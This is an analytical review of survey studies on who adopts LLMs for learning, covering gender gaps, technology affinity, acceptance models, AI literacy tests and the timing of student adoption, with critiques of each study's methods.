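| Mean ATI score | 3.25 | 3.57 | 4.04 |

The 87% is not an estimate for Germany as a whole. Participants had to be fluent in English, and although the invitation welcomed non-users, it described a study of how people use LLMs for learning and productivity.

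People who learned with LLMs were younger, more often men, and scored higher on ATI than people who used LLMs only for other things. All three differences were statistically significant. The ATI difference was moderate, at a little over half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen learner would have a higher ATI score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The means used for this comparison come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the learners' mean as 3.92 on a scale that supposedly ends at 5, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

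In this survey, men and women differed more in whether they had learned with an LLM than in whether they had ever used one. The counts imply that 93% of the men and 83% of the women had learned with an LLM, while 99% of the men and 97% of the women had used one at some time. A study of the same people that measured only whether they had ever used an LLM would have found almost no gender gap.

The survey included only 15 non-users, so it can establish very little about people who have never started using LLMs. Six of them (40%) had a university degree, compared with 57% of the learners, but the true share among non-users could be between about 16% and 68%. The income difference is more suggestive, since 13 of the 15 had household incomes below €50,000, compared with 53% of those who had used an LLM. That fits the income gaps in larger surveys, though the sample is still very small.

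Terzimehić and colleagues call technical affinity, rather than knowledge of AI, the main driver of adoption, because scores on a short AI test hardly differed between the groups. However, they compared the groups on one trait at a time. If men in the sample also had higher ATI scores, part of the ATI difference between the groups could reflect gender, or part of the gender difference could reflect ATI. Ranking age, gender and ATI as predictors of who learns with an LLM would require an analysis that includes all three together.

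The paper also says its learners resemble early adopters of other technologies. By February 2025, ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, and about a third of the learners had been learning with LLMs for over a year. Most of the rest had started later, so they were hardly early adopters in Rogers's sense. To show that affinity for technology predicts an early start, the researchers would have to compare people who began in the first months with those who began in 2024.

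### Why some users do not learn with LLMs

Of the 83 people who used LLMs but not for learning, 52 doubted the reliability of the answers and 44 preferred traditional ways of learning. Another 25 cited ethical concerns, 20 a lack of motivation, and 19 worries about data privacy. Only 12 thought they lacked the skills, and only two mentioned a ban by their school or university. Mistrust was also the most common reason among the 15 people who had never used an LLM, given by six of them.

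Mistrust may be less decisive than these answers suggest, because people who learn with LLMs also know about the errors. Among these learners, 68% reported misinformation as a problem they had encountered, while 63% of non-learners doubted the reliability of the answers. The questions were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Both groups seem to know that LLMs make mistakes, but they differ on whether the help is worth the effort of checking the answers. People content with books and search engines have less reason to make that effort.

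Most of the 83 people (51) had no intention of ever learning with an LLM. Better accuracy might persuade 35, and a recommendation from AI experts and educators might persuade 23. Twelve people named an obstacle that training in how to write prompts would address.

### Four profiles of learners

Terzimehić and colleagues then looked for types among the 678 learners using latent class analysis. This method assumes that people belong to a small number of hidden groups, or classes, and that the classes explain why certain answers tend to go together. Summarising texts and using a laptop may go together across the whole sample, for example, because both are common among university students. Within a single class, the model treats the answers as unrelated. It gives the probability of a person's whole set of answers as

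P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(answer j | class k)

where πₖ is the share of people in class k. The symbol Π multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers within a class, and Σ adds up the results across classes. The computer starts with a guess at all these numbers and works out how likely each person is to belong to each class. It then uses those likelihoods to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the numbers settle.

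Two of the published classes illustrate how the method assigns people to classes. Among "Adaptive Power Users", who make up 25.7% of learners, 94% use LLMs to summarise content and 81% use them on a smartphone. Among "Structured Knowledge Builders", who make up 23.8%, the figures are 77% and 53%. For someone who does both, multiplying these figures gives 0.257 × 0.94 × 0.81 = 0.196 for the first class and 0.238 × 0.77 × 0.53 = 0.097 for the second. Based on these two answers alone, that person is about twice as likely to be a Power User as a Knowledge Builder. The full analysis used answers about devices, learning contexts and tasks, about 30 in all, judging from the published fit statistics.

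Adding classes always improves the model's fit to the data, so the researchers used two measures of fit that penalise each additional number the model estimates. Four classes gave the best balance between fit and simplicity.

| Profile | Share of learners | Typical use | Women in this profile | Men in this profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Knowledge Builders | 23.8% | University work, mostly on laptops: summarising, understanding concepts | 31% | 16% |
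| Self-Guided Explorers | 26.1% | Hobbies and practical skills, mostly on phones: looking up facts | 30% | 24% |
| Analytical Problem Solvers | 24.4% | Solving problems at a desktop computer, few other tasks | 14% | 34% |
| Adaptive Power Users | 25.7% | Nearly every task, in most contexts and on several devices | 25% | 27% |

The profiles differ partly in how much people do, although their names suggest distinct kinds of people. Power Users do more of almost everything, and Analytical Problem Solvers do less than the others.

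A regression then tested which traits predicted a person's profile, with Power Users as the comparison group. People with higher ATI scores were more likely to be Power Users than to fit any of the other three profiles. This supports the idea that affinity for technology goes with experimenting widely, but it is slightly circular. One ATI statement is about trying to make full use of a system's capabilities, and someone who uses an LLM for everything might agree with it for that reason. Belief that LLMs improve learning also consistently predicted profile. Each extra point on that rating cut the odds of being a Knowledge Builder rather than a Power User to about a third. Older people were more likely to be Self-Guided Explorers than Power Users, with odds about 1.5 times as high for every ten years of age. Together, the traits improved the model's fit only modestly (a pseudo R² of 0.083,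 where 0 means no improvement).

Among the people in Terzimehić and colleagues' study who learned with an LLM, 34% of men and 14% of women were Analytical Problem Solvers, one of four user profiles. That gap of 20 percentage points is larger than the 9-point gap in whether people learned with an LLM at all. In the regression, men's odds of being Problem Solvers rather than Power Users were 2.9 times women's. Terzimehić and colleagues conclude that gender matters less once people have started, pointing out that men and women are fairly evenly represented among Explorers and Power Users. But the other two profiles, which contain almost half of the learners, are far from even.

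More accurately, gender had little to do with whether someone became a very versatile user, but a good deal to do with the kind of use among everyone else. Part of this may come from the choice of questions, because the analysis sorted people partly by device, and nearly all Problem Solvers (98%) used a desktop computer. If more men than women own desktop computers, some of the apparent gender difference in how people learn could be a difference in which devices they own.

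### Worry about AI's risks

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, examined whether worries about AI's effect on society discourage people from using it and help to explain the gender gap. They used a UK government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and a separate sample of 4,947 in 2024. The respondents were not mainly students, and they counted as adopters if they used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. In 2024, 20.4% of men and 14.7% of women did so.

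The researchers combined worries about mental health, climate, data privacy and jobs into an index of perceived risk. They report that the gender gap is wider among people who have these worries, and argue that women are more inclined to hold back because of them. But the survey also asked about other risks, and for most of those the gap was not wider among people who named them.

| Respondents in 2024 | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly | Gap in points | Worry included in the index? |
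|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 | – |
| Worried about mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 | Yes |
| Worried about data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 | Yes |
| Worried about climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 | Yes |
| Worried about job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 | Yes |
| Worried about bias | 15.8% | 22.2% | 6.4 | No |
| Worried about disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 | No |
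| Worried about accountability | 15.2% | 17.1% | 1.9 | No |

The four risks in the index have the widest gender gaps of the 11 specific risks in the published table. An index that included disinformation and accountability would probably have shown a weaker pattern.

The wide gap among people worried about mental health also seems to come from higher use by men rather than noticeably lower use by women. Women with this worry used AI about as much as women in general (13.9% compared with 14.7%), while men with this worry used it much more than men in general (33.4% compared with 20.4%). The group contained only 490 people, so chance may have exaggerated the gap, and the article's main text gives it as 16.8 points rather than 19.5. Still, the direction is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry keeps women away. The figures for data privacy fit that idea better, since women worried about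 privacy used AI less than other women, while men's use hardly differed.

People also have to know something about AI before they can name its risks. Both men and women who worried about the climate used AI more than average, perhaps because people who follow AI closely are more likely to use it and to have heard how much energy it needs. A count of people's worries may therefore partly measure their interest in AI.

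Stephany and Duszynski report even larger gaps for people who combine two characteristics. Among those who worried about mental health and rated their understanding of AI highly, the gap was over 45 points. However, they published figures for any combination with at least 50 respondents, and in a group of 50 the margin of error would be more than 20 points.

They also trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict who used AI weekly, with separate models for men and women in three age groups. Among people aged 18 to 35, the risk index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both. Given one weekly user and one other person, the models identified the weekly user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The importance rankings don't show whether worried people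 used AI more or less.

Finally, Stephany and Duszynski matched 2023 respondents with 2024 respondents of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation, and counted how often the 2024 respondent used AI more. For women aged 18 to 35, this happened in 34% of pairs where the later respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. For men the figures were 38% and 22%. Only the women's gap of 20 points was statistically significant, but the men's gap of 16 points is far too close to it to show that optimism matters more to women. For a better self-rated understanding of AI, the gap was 13 points for women and 27 for men, so training might help men more. However, the pairs consist of different people, and Stephany and Duszynski warn against treating the results as causal. Using AI may also make people more optimistic about it.

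### Is caution a deficit?

*The GenAI gender gap in higher education* (2026), in *Teaching in Higher Education*, objects that articles on the gap often treat women's lower use as a shortage of skill or confidence. Female students who use AI with caution mention academic integrity, the accuracy of the answers and the effect on their critical thinking. The article argues that teachers want every student to weigh these concerns, and that treating men's habits as the norm could encourage uncritical use by everyone. It adds that the gap is especially large among high-achieving women, which would be odd if lack of ability were the cause. Stephany and Duszynski take a similar view of adults in general, and conclude that reducing AI's harms would do more for equality than urging women to worry less.

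The argument is strongest against programmes that would count any rise in women's use as a success. Several findings support it. Among US students who avoid AI for schoolwork, far more call its use unethical or cheating than say they don't know how to use it. Few of the German non-learners felt they lacked the skills.

But cautious students can still use a chatbot. They can ask it to explain a theorem, check the explanation against a textbook and write the proof alone. Most of the Germans who learned with LLMs had encountered misinformation and kept using them, so knowing about the errors doesn't have to stop people. Students who have never tried a chatbot have also had less chance to learn where it goes wrong. Even well-founded caution may put students at a disadvantage if employers come to expect experience with AI, which is why Stephany and Duszynski still regard the gap as a source of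 inequality. Surveys of use can't show how large that disadvantage is, because they don't measure what cautious students lose or gain.

### Personality

Personality seems to add little to these attitudes. Psychologists commonly describe it by the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness or imagination. Deng, Liu and Zhai (2025), in *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI*, gave a 50-item test of these traits to 363 students at a US public university. The traits explained about 3% of the variation in AI use beyond what year of study and native language explained. More conscientious students used AI slightly less. Men and women did not differ, another exception to the usual gender gap.

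Imaginative and curious students, those high in openness, used AI slightly less than others in this sample. In the German survey, too, openness was no higher among people who learned with LLMs than among those who used them only for other things. ATI is a narrower trait, closer to curiosity about how machines work, and Franke and colleagues found that it correlated weakly at most with the Big Five.

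### The Technology Acceptance Model and UTAUT

Much of the research on students and ChatGPT examines students' views of the tool itself, using models developed for office software. As Jo explains in *From concerns to benefits* (2024), the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989, starts with the beliefs that a system would improve one's performance (perceived usefulness) and that using it would take little effort (perceived ease of use). Together these beliefs shape a person's attitude to the system, which shapes their intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. Jo added obstacles to the model and found that worries about privacy, fear of technology and guilt were each associated with a weaker intention to use ChatGPT.

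In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged TAM with seven other models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It renames usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease of use "effort expectancy", and adds the influence of other people and the practical conditions for use. Researchers often add other factors. Strzelecki (2024), in *ChatGPT in higher education*, included enjoyment and personal innovativeness, which is a willingness to try new information technology and resembles ATI. His data came from 528 students at a Polish university in March 2023. Packeer Mohamed, Baharom and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Anthropomorphism as Additional Predictors of ChatGPT Usage Behaviour*, surveyed 384 students at a Malaysian university and asked how intelligent and human ChatGPT seemed.

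The table shows how strongly each factor is linked to intention. A coefficient of 0.30 means that scoring one standard deviation higher on the factor is associated with scoring 0.30 standard deviations higher on intention, if the other factors are equal.

| Factor | What it means | Poland | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | ChatGPT helps with my studies | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Effort expectancy | ChatGPT is easy to use | 0.09 | 0.15 |
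| Social influence | Others want or encourage me to use it | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the equipment and knowledge I need | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Enjoyment | Using ChatGPT is fun | 0.20 | – |
| Personal innovativeness | I like trying new technology | 0.10 | – |
| Perceived intelligence | ChatGPT seems knowledgeable and capable | – | 0.14 |
| Perceived humanness | ChatGPT seems natural and lifelike | – | 0.18 |

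Finding ChatGPT useful had the strongest link in both countries. A general liking for new technology mattered much less once the model included opinions of ChatGPT itself. It may still matter, because people who enjoy new technology may be quicker to find ChatGPT useful and fun, in which case part of its effect would appear in the model as an effect of those opinions.

In UTAUT, age and gender are moderators, which means they change how strongly a factor affects intention or use. Suppose a one-point rise in perceived usefulness raises intention by half a point among men and a quarter of a point among women. Gender then moderates the effect of usefulness, even if men and women currently have the same average intention. A campaign that convinced everyone of ChatGPT's usefulness would create a gender gap in intention. In the original 2003 study of workers and office systems, usefulness mattered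 more to men and younger people, while ease of use mattered more to women.

The Polish and Malaysian studies did not test whether this holds for ChatGPT. Strzelecki left out the moderators and instead compared bachelor's and master's students at one university. Other people's opinions were more strongly linked with intention to use ChatGPT among master's students (0.33 compared with 0.13), while enjoyment was linked with intention only among bachelor's students (0.26). He also cites a study in which social influence affected men's use of ChatGPT more than women's, the opposite of what the original theory suggests.

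### How much intention and use the models explain

Researchers usually judge these models by explained variance (R²), the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for. The models explain students' intentions better than their reported use. *Behavioral Intention and Actual Use of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (Hester, 2026) tested only the link between intention and use, with answers from 751 students and staff.

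| Sample | Intention explained | Reported use explained | Reduction in typical error when predicting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 students in Poland | 65.8% | 51.8% | 31% |
| 384 students in Malaysia | 48.3% | 16.5% | 9% |
| 751 students and staff | – | 23.9% | 13% |

Some of the results in the last column are modest. Hester measured frequency of use in steps from 0 (never) to 7 (several times a day). Someone who predicted the average for everybody would typically be wrong by about 2.1 steps. Knowing each person's intention would reduce the typical error to about 1.8 steps.

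The Polish model also uses facilitating conditions to predict use, but judging from the published coefficients, intention alone would have explained about 50% of the variance in use. Part of the contrast with Malaysia probably comes from how the researchers measured use. Strzelecki asked how often students used ChatGPT. Packeer Mohamed and colleagues asked how far students agreed with three statements, including that they used the free version. A heavy user who paid for a subscription would disagree with that statement and so appear to use ChatGPT less. Their sample also contained only people who had already used ChatGPT, half of them daily, so the study could not compare users with non-users.

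Differences in measurement explain less of the contrast with Hester, who used the same three intention questions as Strzelecki and a similar frequency scale. The survey date may explain more. In March 2023 many students had not yet tried ChatGPT, and a sample with many non-users who also have little intention of using it produces a strong correlation between intention and use.

Two of the three questions about intention ask whether people intend to "continue" using ChatGPT, and someone who has never used it can hardly agree. The order in time is also wrong for a prediction, because an intention to continue next year can't have caused someone to start last year. It is at least as likely that regular users intend to continue because they have formed a habit. Answers from a single questionnaire can also share errors that make links like the one between intention and use look stronger than they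 are.

### Why users' opinions reveal little about who starts

The same difficulty affects usefulness, the strongest factor in these models. A student can judge whether ChatGPT speeds up coursework only after trying it, so a high rating may be a result of use. Suppose that 100 students try ChatGPT only because a friend showed it to them. Sixty find it useful and keep using it, and 40 don't and stop. A survey a year later would find a strong link between usefulness and use, although opinions of its usefulness didn't influence who started. A survey of current users alone would miss the 40 who stopped.

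Such surveys can help explain why people keep using ChatGPT, or use it more than others. To learn what makes people start, researchers would need to ask non-users what they expect and then see which of them try it.

People's recollections suggest that expected usefulness may not have been their main reason for starting. When Terzimehić and colleagues asked their 678 learners what had led them to learn with LLMs, 76% mentioned curiosity and 37% a recommendation from someone they knew, but only 23% mentioned encouragement from an employer, school or university. Some of those who answered a further question about how their use had changed said they had started out of curiosity and only later found the tasks LLMs were good for.

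## Surveys of AI literacy: tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge

People can judge ChatGPT's usefulness only after trying it, but they can learn about AI from a course, a book or the news without using a chatbot. Knowledge of AI might therefore predict who starts using it better than judgments of usefulness do. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI is and what it can and cannot do. Some researchers test it, while others ask people to rate their own. People who rate their knowledge highly usually use AI more, but those who score well on tests often don't, and in several studies they were less keen on it.

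### Tests with right answers

*A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 30-question test given to 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US in December 2023. The questions, all but one of them multiple choice, cover what counts as AI, how machines learn from data, what AI does better or worse than people, and the ethical and legal problems it raises. Students averaged 15 right answers, and guessing alone would have produced about 7.5. The average student therefore did about as well as someone who knew ten answers and guessed the other twenty.

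Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used similar tests. One question was how supervised machine learning algorithms learn, and the options were labelled data, rewards and punishments, observing human behaviour, and intrinsic motivation. The right answer is labelled data, meaning examples already marked with the correct result, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog".

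A simple count of right answers treats easy and hard questions alike. Hornberger and colleagues therefore estimated each student's literacy with a model in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's literacy, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates students who know more from those who know less. The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. A student whose literacy equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right. The researchers also looked for questions that were easier for one group than for another with the same literacy. They dropped two that favoured students from particular countries and found none that favoured men or women.

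Other tests focus on generative AI. For *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) gave one such test to 6,746 new students at two US universities. The test covers prompts, false answers and privacy as well as how the technology works. Students got 63% of the questions right at Auburn University and 54% at James Madison University. The Auburn students took the test at home without supervision, so some may have looked up the answers.

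### Why self-ratings differ from test scores

Most researchers ask people to judge their own knowledge of AI, which takes less time than testing it. Jones reviewed 39 studies of AI literacy among students and found that most relied on self-reports and few used objective tests. In a typical item, people rate how far they agree that they understand the basic principles of AI.

Hornberger and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own AI literacy correlated only modestly with their test scores. German students scored highest on the test but rated themselves lowest. US students rated themselves highest but scored no better than British students.

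People need some knowledge of AI to notice what they don't know, so a student who has never heard of training data can't recognise it as a gap. People also tend to compare themselves with their peers, so an engineer among engineers may give a lower self-rating than a historian who knows much less. Hornberger and colleagues add that Americans may judge themselves more generously, and that learners are often overconfident about new skills. Tests and self-ratings may also measure different things. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can reasonably claim to know a lot about AI tools without knowing what labelled data are.

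Random error weakens the correlation further. The test has a reliability of 0.74, and if the self-rating has a reliability of 0.85, the observed correlation will be √(0.74 × 0.85) = 0.79 times the true one. A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.40. Shorter tests are less reliable. In *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues cut their test to ten questions, which take under five minutes, and accepted a loss of reliability. By the standard formula for shortening a test, five typical questions from the long version would have a reliability of about 0.34.

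### Self-rated knowledge and the gender gap

The best-known result on self-rated knowledge comes from *The gen AI gender gap* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements paper that analysed a February 2024 survey of 890 US household heads. Respondents rated how much they knew about AI tools from 1 (nothing at all) to 7 (a lot). Men averaged 3.40 and women 2.71. In the 12 months before the survey, 50% of the men and 37% of the women had used generative AI.

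Adjusting for age, education, income and other background characteristics narrowed the gap in use only from 12.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Adding self-rated knowledge reduced it to 0.5 points. Each extra point of self-rated knowledge multiplied the odds of use by about 2.4.

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that knowledge explains about three-quarters of the gender gap. Their calculation also includes attitudes to privacy and trust, and the benefits and risks people expect from AI. Together, these factors reduced the gap, and knowledge accounted for about 74% of that reduction. Each factor's share depends on how much men and women differ on it, multiplied by how strongly it is associated with use when the other factors are equal.

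The calculation gives the same result whether knowledge leads to use or use leads people to rate their knowledge more highly. Suppose that more men than women try AI for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and that everyone who has tried it then rates their knowledge 5 and everyone else rates theirs 2. With the survey's rates of use, men would average 3.50 and women 3.11. Everyone with a rating of 5 would be a user and nobody with a rating of 2 would be, so there would be no gender gap in use among people with the same rating. Self-rated knowledge would then appear to explain the whole gap, even though it caused none of it.

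The question's wording and position make this problem more likely. The question named ChatGPT, Google Bard and DALL-E as examples and came just before the one about use, so respondents may have judged their knowledge partly by how often they had used these tools. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that knowledge and use are closely linked and that their findings are not necessarily causal. Self-rated knowledge also accounts for less of the gap in weekly use, where women's odds were 0.57 times men's before the researchers adjusted for it and 0.77 times afterwards.

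Students' self-rated literacy was also associated with their intention to use ChatGPT in *Beyond the hype* (Essel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 461 students at a Ghanaian university. Students who rated their ChatGPT literacy one standard deviation higher scored 0.72 standard deviations higher on intention. Women rated their literacy higher than men did and had stronger intentions, reversing the usual gender gap on both measures. But everyone in the sample had already used ChatGPT for at least three months, so the survey can't show whether self-rated literacy predicts who starts using it.

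### Test scores and use

In the German survey of everyday learning by Terzimehić and colleagues, people who learned with LLMs averaged 3.0 right answers out of five. Those who used LLMs only for other things averaged 3.2, and those who had never used one averaged 2.9. There were too few non-users for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that people who learn with LLMs know more about AI than other users do.

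Comparing countries gives a different result. In the survey by Hornberger and colleagues, 43.8% of German students used AI often or very often for their education, compared with 33% of British and 29.5% of US students. German students, who used AI most often, also had the highest test scores, while US students used it least often despite being the most confident. However, three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the German sample contained more engineering and technology students.

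### Do people who know less want AI more?

Tully and colleagues reported that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it. Receptivity is broader than adoption, and the researchers measured it differently from study to study. The correlations below are calculated from their published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI knowledge |
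|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Favourable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Favourable views of AI products | −0.07 |
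| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the task |

The largest correlation compares whole countries, so it can't show that individuals who know less are more receptive. It also comes from 2021 surveys, before ChatGPT appeared. The correlations between individuals are weak to moderate.

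The undergraduates in Study 2 took a 25-question test and read a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem, on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would typically give a rating a quarter of a point below that of a student with 15. Students who did better on the test were also less likely to say they would use the tool at all. The study did not record whether students later used the tool as they said they would.

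Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. Software that judges jokes may inspire awe in someone who believes the task requires a sense of humour, but less in someone who knows that the software matches patterns. In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower scores agreed more strongly that AI seems magical, but they did not think more highly of it in other ways. In Study 5 they rated it as less capable and feared it more.

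If this explanation is right, the link between knowledge of AI and preference for it should depend on the task, and Study 7 supports that. People who knew less had a stronger preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while the preference was stronger among people who knew more on tasks such as checking facts. Students use LLMs for both kinds of task, so a survey about creative writing and one about checking calculations could find opposite links between knowledge and use.

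A more direct test of the explanation did not support it. Tully and colleagues described AI music as magical to some of 1,032 adults and as efficient to the others, then asked how likely they would be to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. The link between knowledge and willingness did not differ significantly between the two groups. In Study 4, the feeling that AI is magical accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between knowledge and receptivity.

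Careless answers could also produce some of these results. People who click at random do badly on a test, and they average about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They will therefore look unusually receptive to AI when attentive people mostly prefer a human for a task, and unusually reluctant when attentive people mostly prefer AI, which could help produce the reversal in Study 7. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the result remained significant without them. Most of the other studies turned away people who failed a simple check at the start, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation.

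The tests may also partly measure general education. The 25-question version asks about US health privacy law and a security standard for payment cards. In Study 3, scores on a 17-question version correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. AI knowledge was still linked to use after adjustment for quiz scores.

### A challenge to the result for ChatGPT

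Study 3 is the only one of the seven in which participants reported what they had actually used. Its measure of use averaged their answers about writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data, separating writing assistants from the other tools. About two-thirds of the participants had used a writing assistant in the previous six months, but for each of the other kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% had not used it.

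The table shows how a test score one standard deviation higher changes the odds of having used a tool at all. The first set of adjustments covers age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. The second, from the original study, leaves out age and income but adds technology readiness, a measure of how inclined people are to adopt new technology.

| Tools | Odds ratio, first adjustments | Odds ratio, original adjustments |
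|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants such as ChatGPT | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.79 (not significant) |
| The other four kinds | 0.68 | 0.61 |

People who knew less were clearly more likely to have tried the less common tools. For writing assistants, the first estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 1.21, so greater knowledge could be associated with slightly more use or somewhat less. When Inouzhe Valdes analysed the full frequency scale with the original adjustments, people who knew more used writing assistants significantly less often.

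Technology readiness probably accounts for much of the difference between the columns. People who are readier to adopt technology tend to know more about AI and use it more, which partly hides any negative link between knowledge and use. Among people equally keen on technology, those who know less may use ChatGPT more. But across the whole sample, AI knowledge hardly differed between people who had used a writing assistant and people who had not. This fits the flat scores in the German survey. The claim that people who know less use AI more is therefore weakest for the tools most students use.

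### Which comes first, knowledge or use?

Knowing about AI may lead people to use LLMs, or using LLMs may teach them about AI. Using LLMs may also make people feel more knowledgeable without teaching them much. Another possibility is that a technical course leads students both to learn about AI and to use it, with no direct link between the two. A survey that questions people only once can't separate these possibilities. Researchers would need to test people who have never used an LLM, ask them to rate their own knowledge, and repeat both after some have started using one.

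| Explanation | Before anyone starts | After some people start |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge leads to use | Future users score higher, even within the same field | Their scores need not change |
| Use raises knowledge | Future users score the same as others | Their test scores and self-ratings rise |
| Use raises only confidence | Future users score the same as others | Their self-ratings rise, but not their test scores |
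| Field of study drives both | Future users score higher, but not within the same field | Their scores need not change |

If knowledge makes AI less appealing, as Tully and colleagues argue, future users would have lower scores before they start. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Even a clear difference in scores before anyone starts could come from another trait, such as interest in technology. The strongest test would be to teach a randomly chosen group of non-users about AI and count how many then start using it. Teaching can raise scores; Finney and colleagues describe a seven-hour course in Hong Kong after which students' scores rose from about 45% to 61%.

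Some evidence suggests that using LLMs teaches people little about how AI works. Hornberger and colleagues note that their 2023 scores were similar to those of German students who took an earlier version of the test before ChatGPT appeared. But they had changed 12 questions and added two countries, and Finney and colleagues put the earlier average at 63%, compared with about 50% in 2023. The comparison is too rough to measure what people learned from chatbots, but it shows no sign of a large rise in knowledge.

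It is more plausible that using AI raises confidence, because this would explain the strong link between self-rated knowledge and use in the US household survey. But use can't be the main reason for differences in confidence between countries, because the US students were the most confident and used AI least for their education.

Field of study probably matters too. In the earlier German study, students of computer science and engineering scored higher than those in non-technical subjects such as the social sciences. Among the new US students, scores hardly differed by major. The tests were different, but one likely reason for the difference between the studies is that technical students learn much of what they know about AI at university. If so, a survey of final-year students could find a link between knowledge and use that did not exist when they arrived.

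### Knowing how AI works and knowing what to do with it

To get help with an essay from a chatbot, a student needs to know that chatbots exist, what to ask them, and when to doubt the answer, but doesn't need to understand supervised learning. None of the 42 questions in Tully and colleagues' two tests covers how to word a request to a chatbot. A student could answer nearly all of them correctly without ever having thought of asking a chatbot for practice questions.

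Some non-users lack this practical knowledge. Two of the 15 non-users in the German survey and many of those in the Italian survey felt unable to use LLMs effectively. Some of the Italian non-users had never heard of chatbots. A demonstration of a few useful tasks would probably help them more than a lecture on neural networks. If Tully and colleagues are right, the lecture might even make AI less appealing.

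Self-ratings probably capture more of this practical knowledge than most tests do, which would help explain why they correlate more closely with use. But people also gain practical knowledge by using the tools. Some of the German learners said they had become better at writing prompts over time. The test that Finney and colleagues used is more promising because it covers practical knowledge without relying on self-ratings. Its developers found that scores predicted how well people did on tasks with generative AI. Researchers could give it to people who have never used an LLM, then follow them to see whether practical knowledge also helps people start.

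## Starting to use an LLM compared with how much it is used afterwards

Practical knowledge of chatbots could help a student start using one, or do more with it after starting. Age, gender and field of study could also affect either stage. A common view is that such characteristics decide who starts but matter much less afterwards. Terzimehić and colleagues, for example, thought gender mattered less among people who already learned with LLMs. Testing this requires asking the same people whether they use LLMs, when they began and how often they use them now, as Contractor and Reyes did in a survey at Middlebury College.

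### When Middlebury students started

Middlebury is a selective college in Vermont with about 2,800 undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes invited all of them by email to take a survey between December 2024 and February 2025, and offered a lottery for gift cards. Of the 739 who began the survey, 634 reached the questions about AI. The researchers weighted the answers so that the mix of majors matched the college's records. Students named the semester in which they had first used AI for academic purposes and said how often they had used it in fall 2024.

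| Started by | All students | Men's lead over women, in points | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spring 2023 | 9.4% | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Spring 2023 | 20.8% | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Fall 2023 | 37.1% | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| Spring 2024 | 57.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| Fall 2024 | 82.7% | 10.3 | 2.1 |

The percentage-point gaps are adjusted for race, type of high school, year of study and field. The odds ratios are rough estimates based on those gaps, the overall rates and the share of men in the sample.

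The gap between men and women was widest in fall 2023, when about half of the men and just over a quarter of the women had started. A year later it had more than halved, to 10.3 points, but most of that narrowing would have happened even if the odds ratio had stayed at 2.7, because the group was approaching full adoption. The gap would then have been about 13 points. The margin of error on the 10.3-point gap is more than six points, so it is unclear from the survey whether gender had become a weaker predictor.

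These dates cover only students who were still using AI in fall 2024, because the 6.0% who had stopped count as non-adopters. If men and women stopped at the same rate, this makes little difference. But if all the students who stopped were women, almost 12% of the women had stopped, enough to erase the final gap. That extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how a gender difference in who stopped can be mistaken for one in who started. Students also had to remember events from up to two years earlier.

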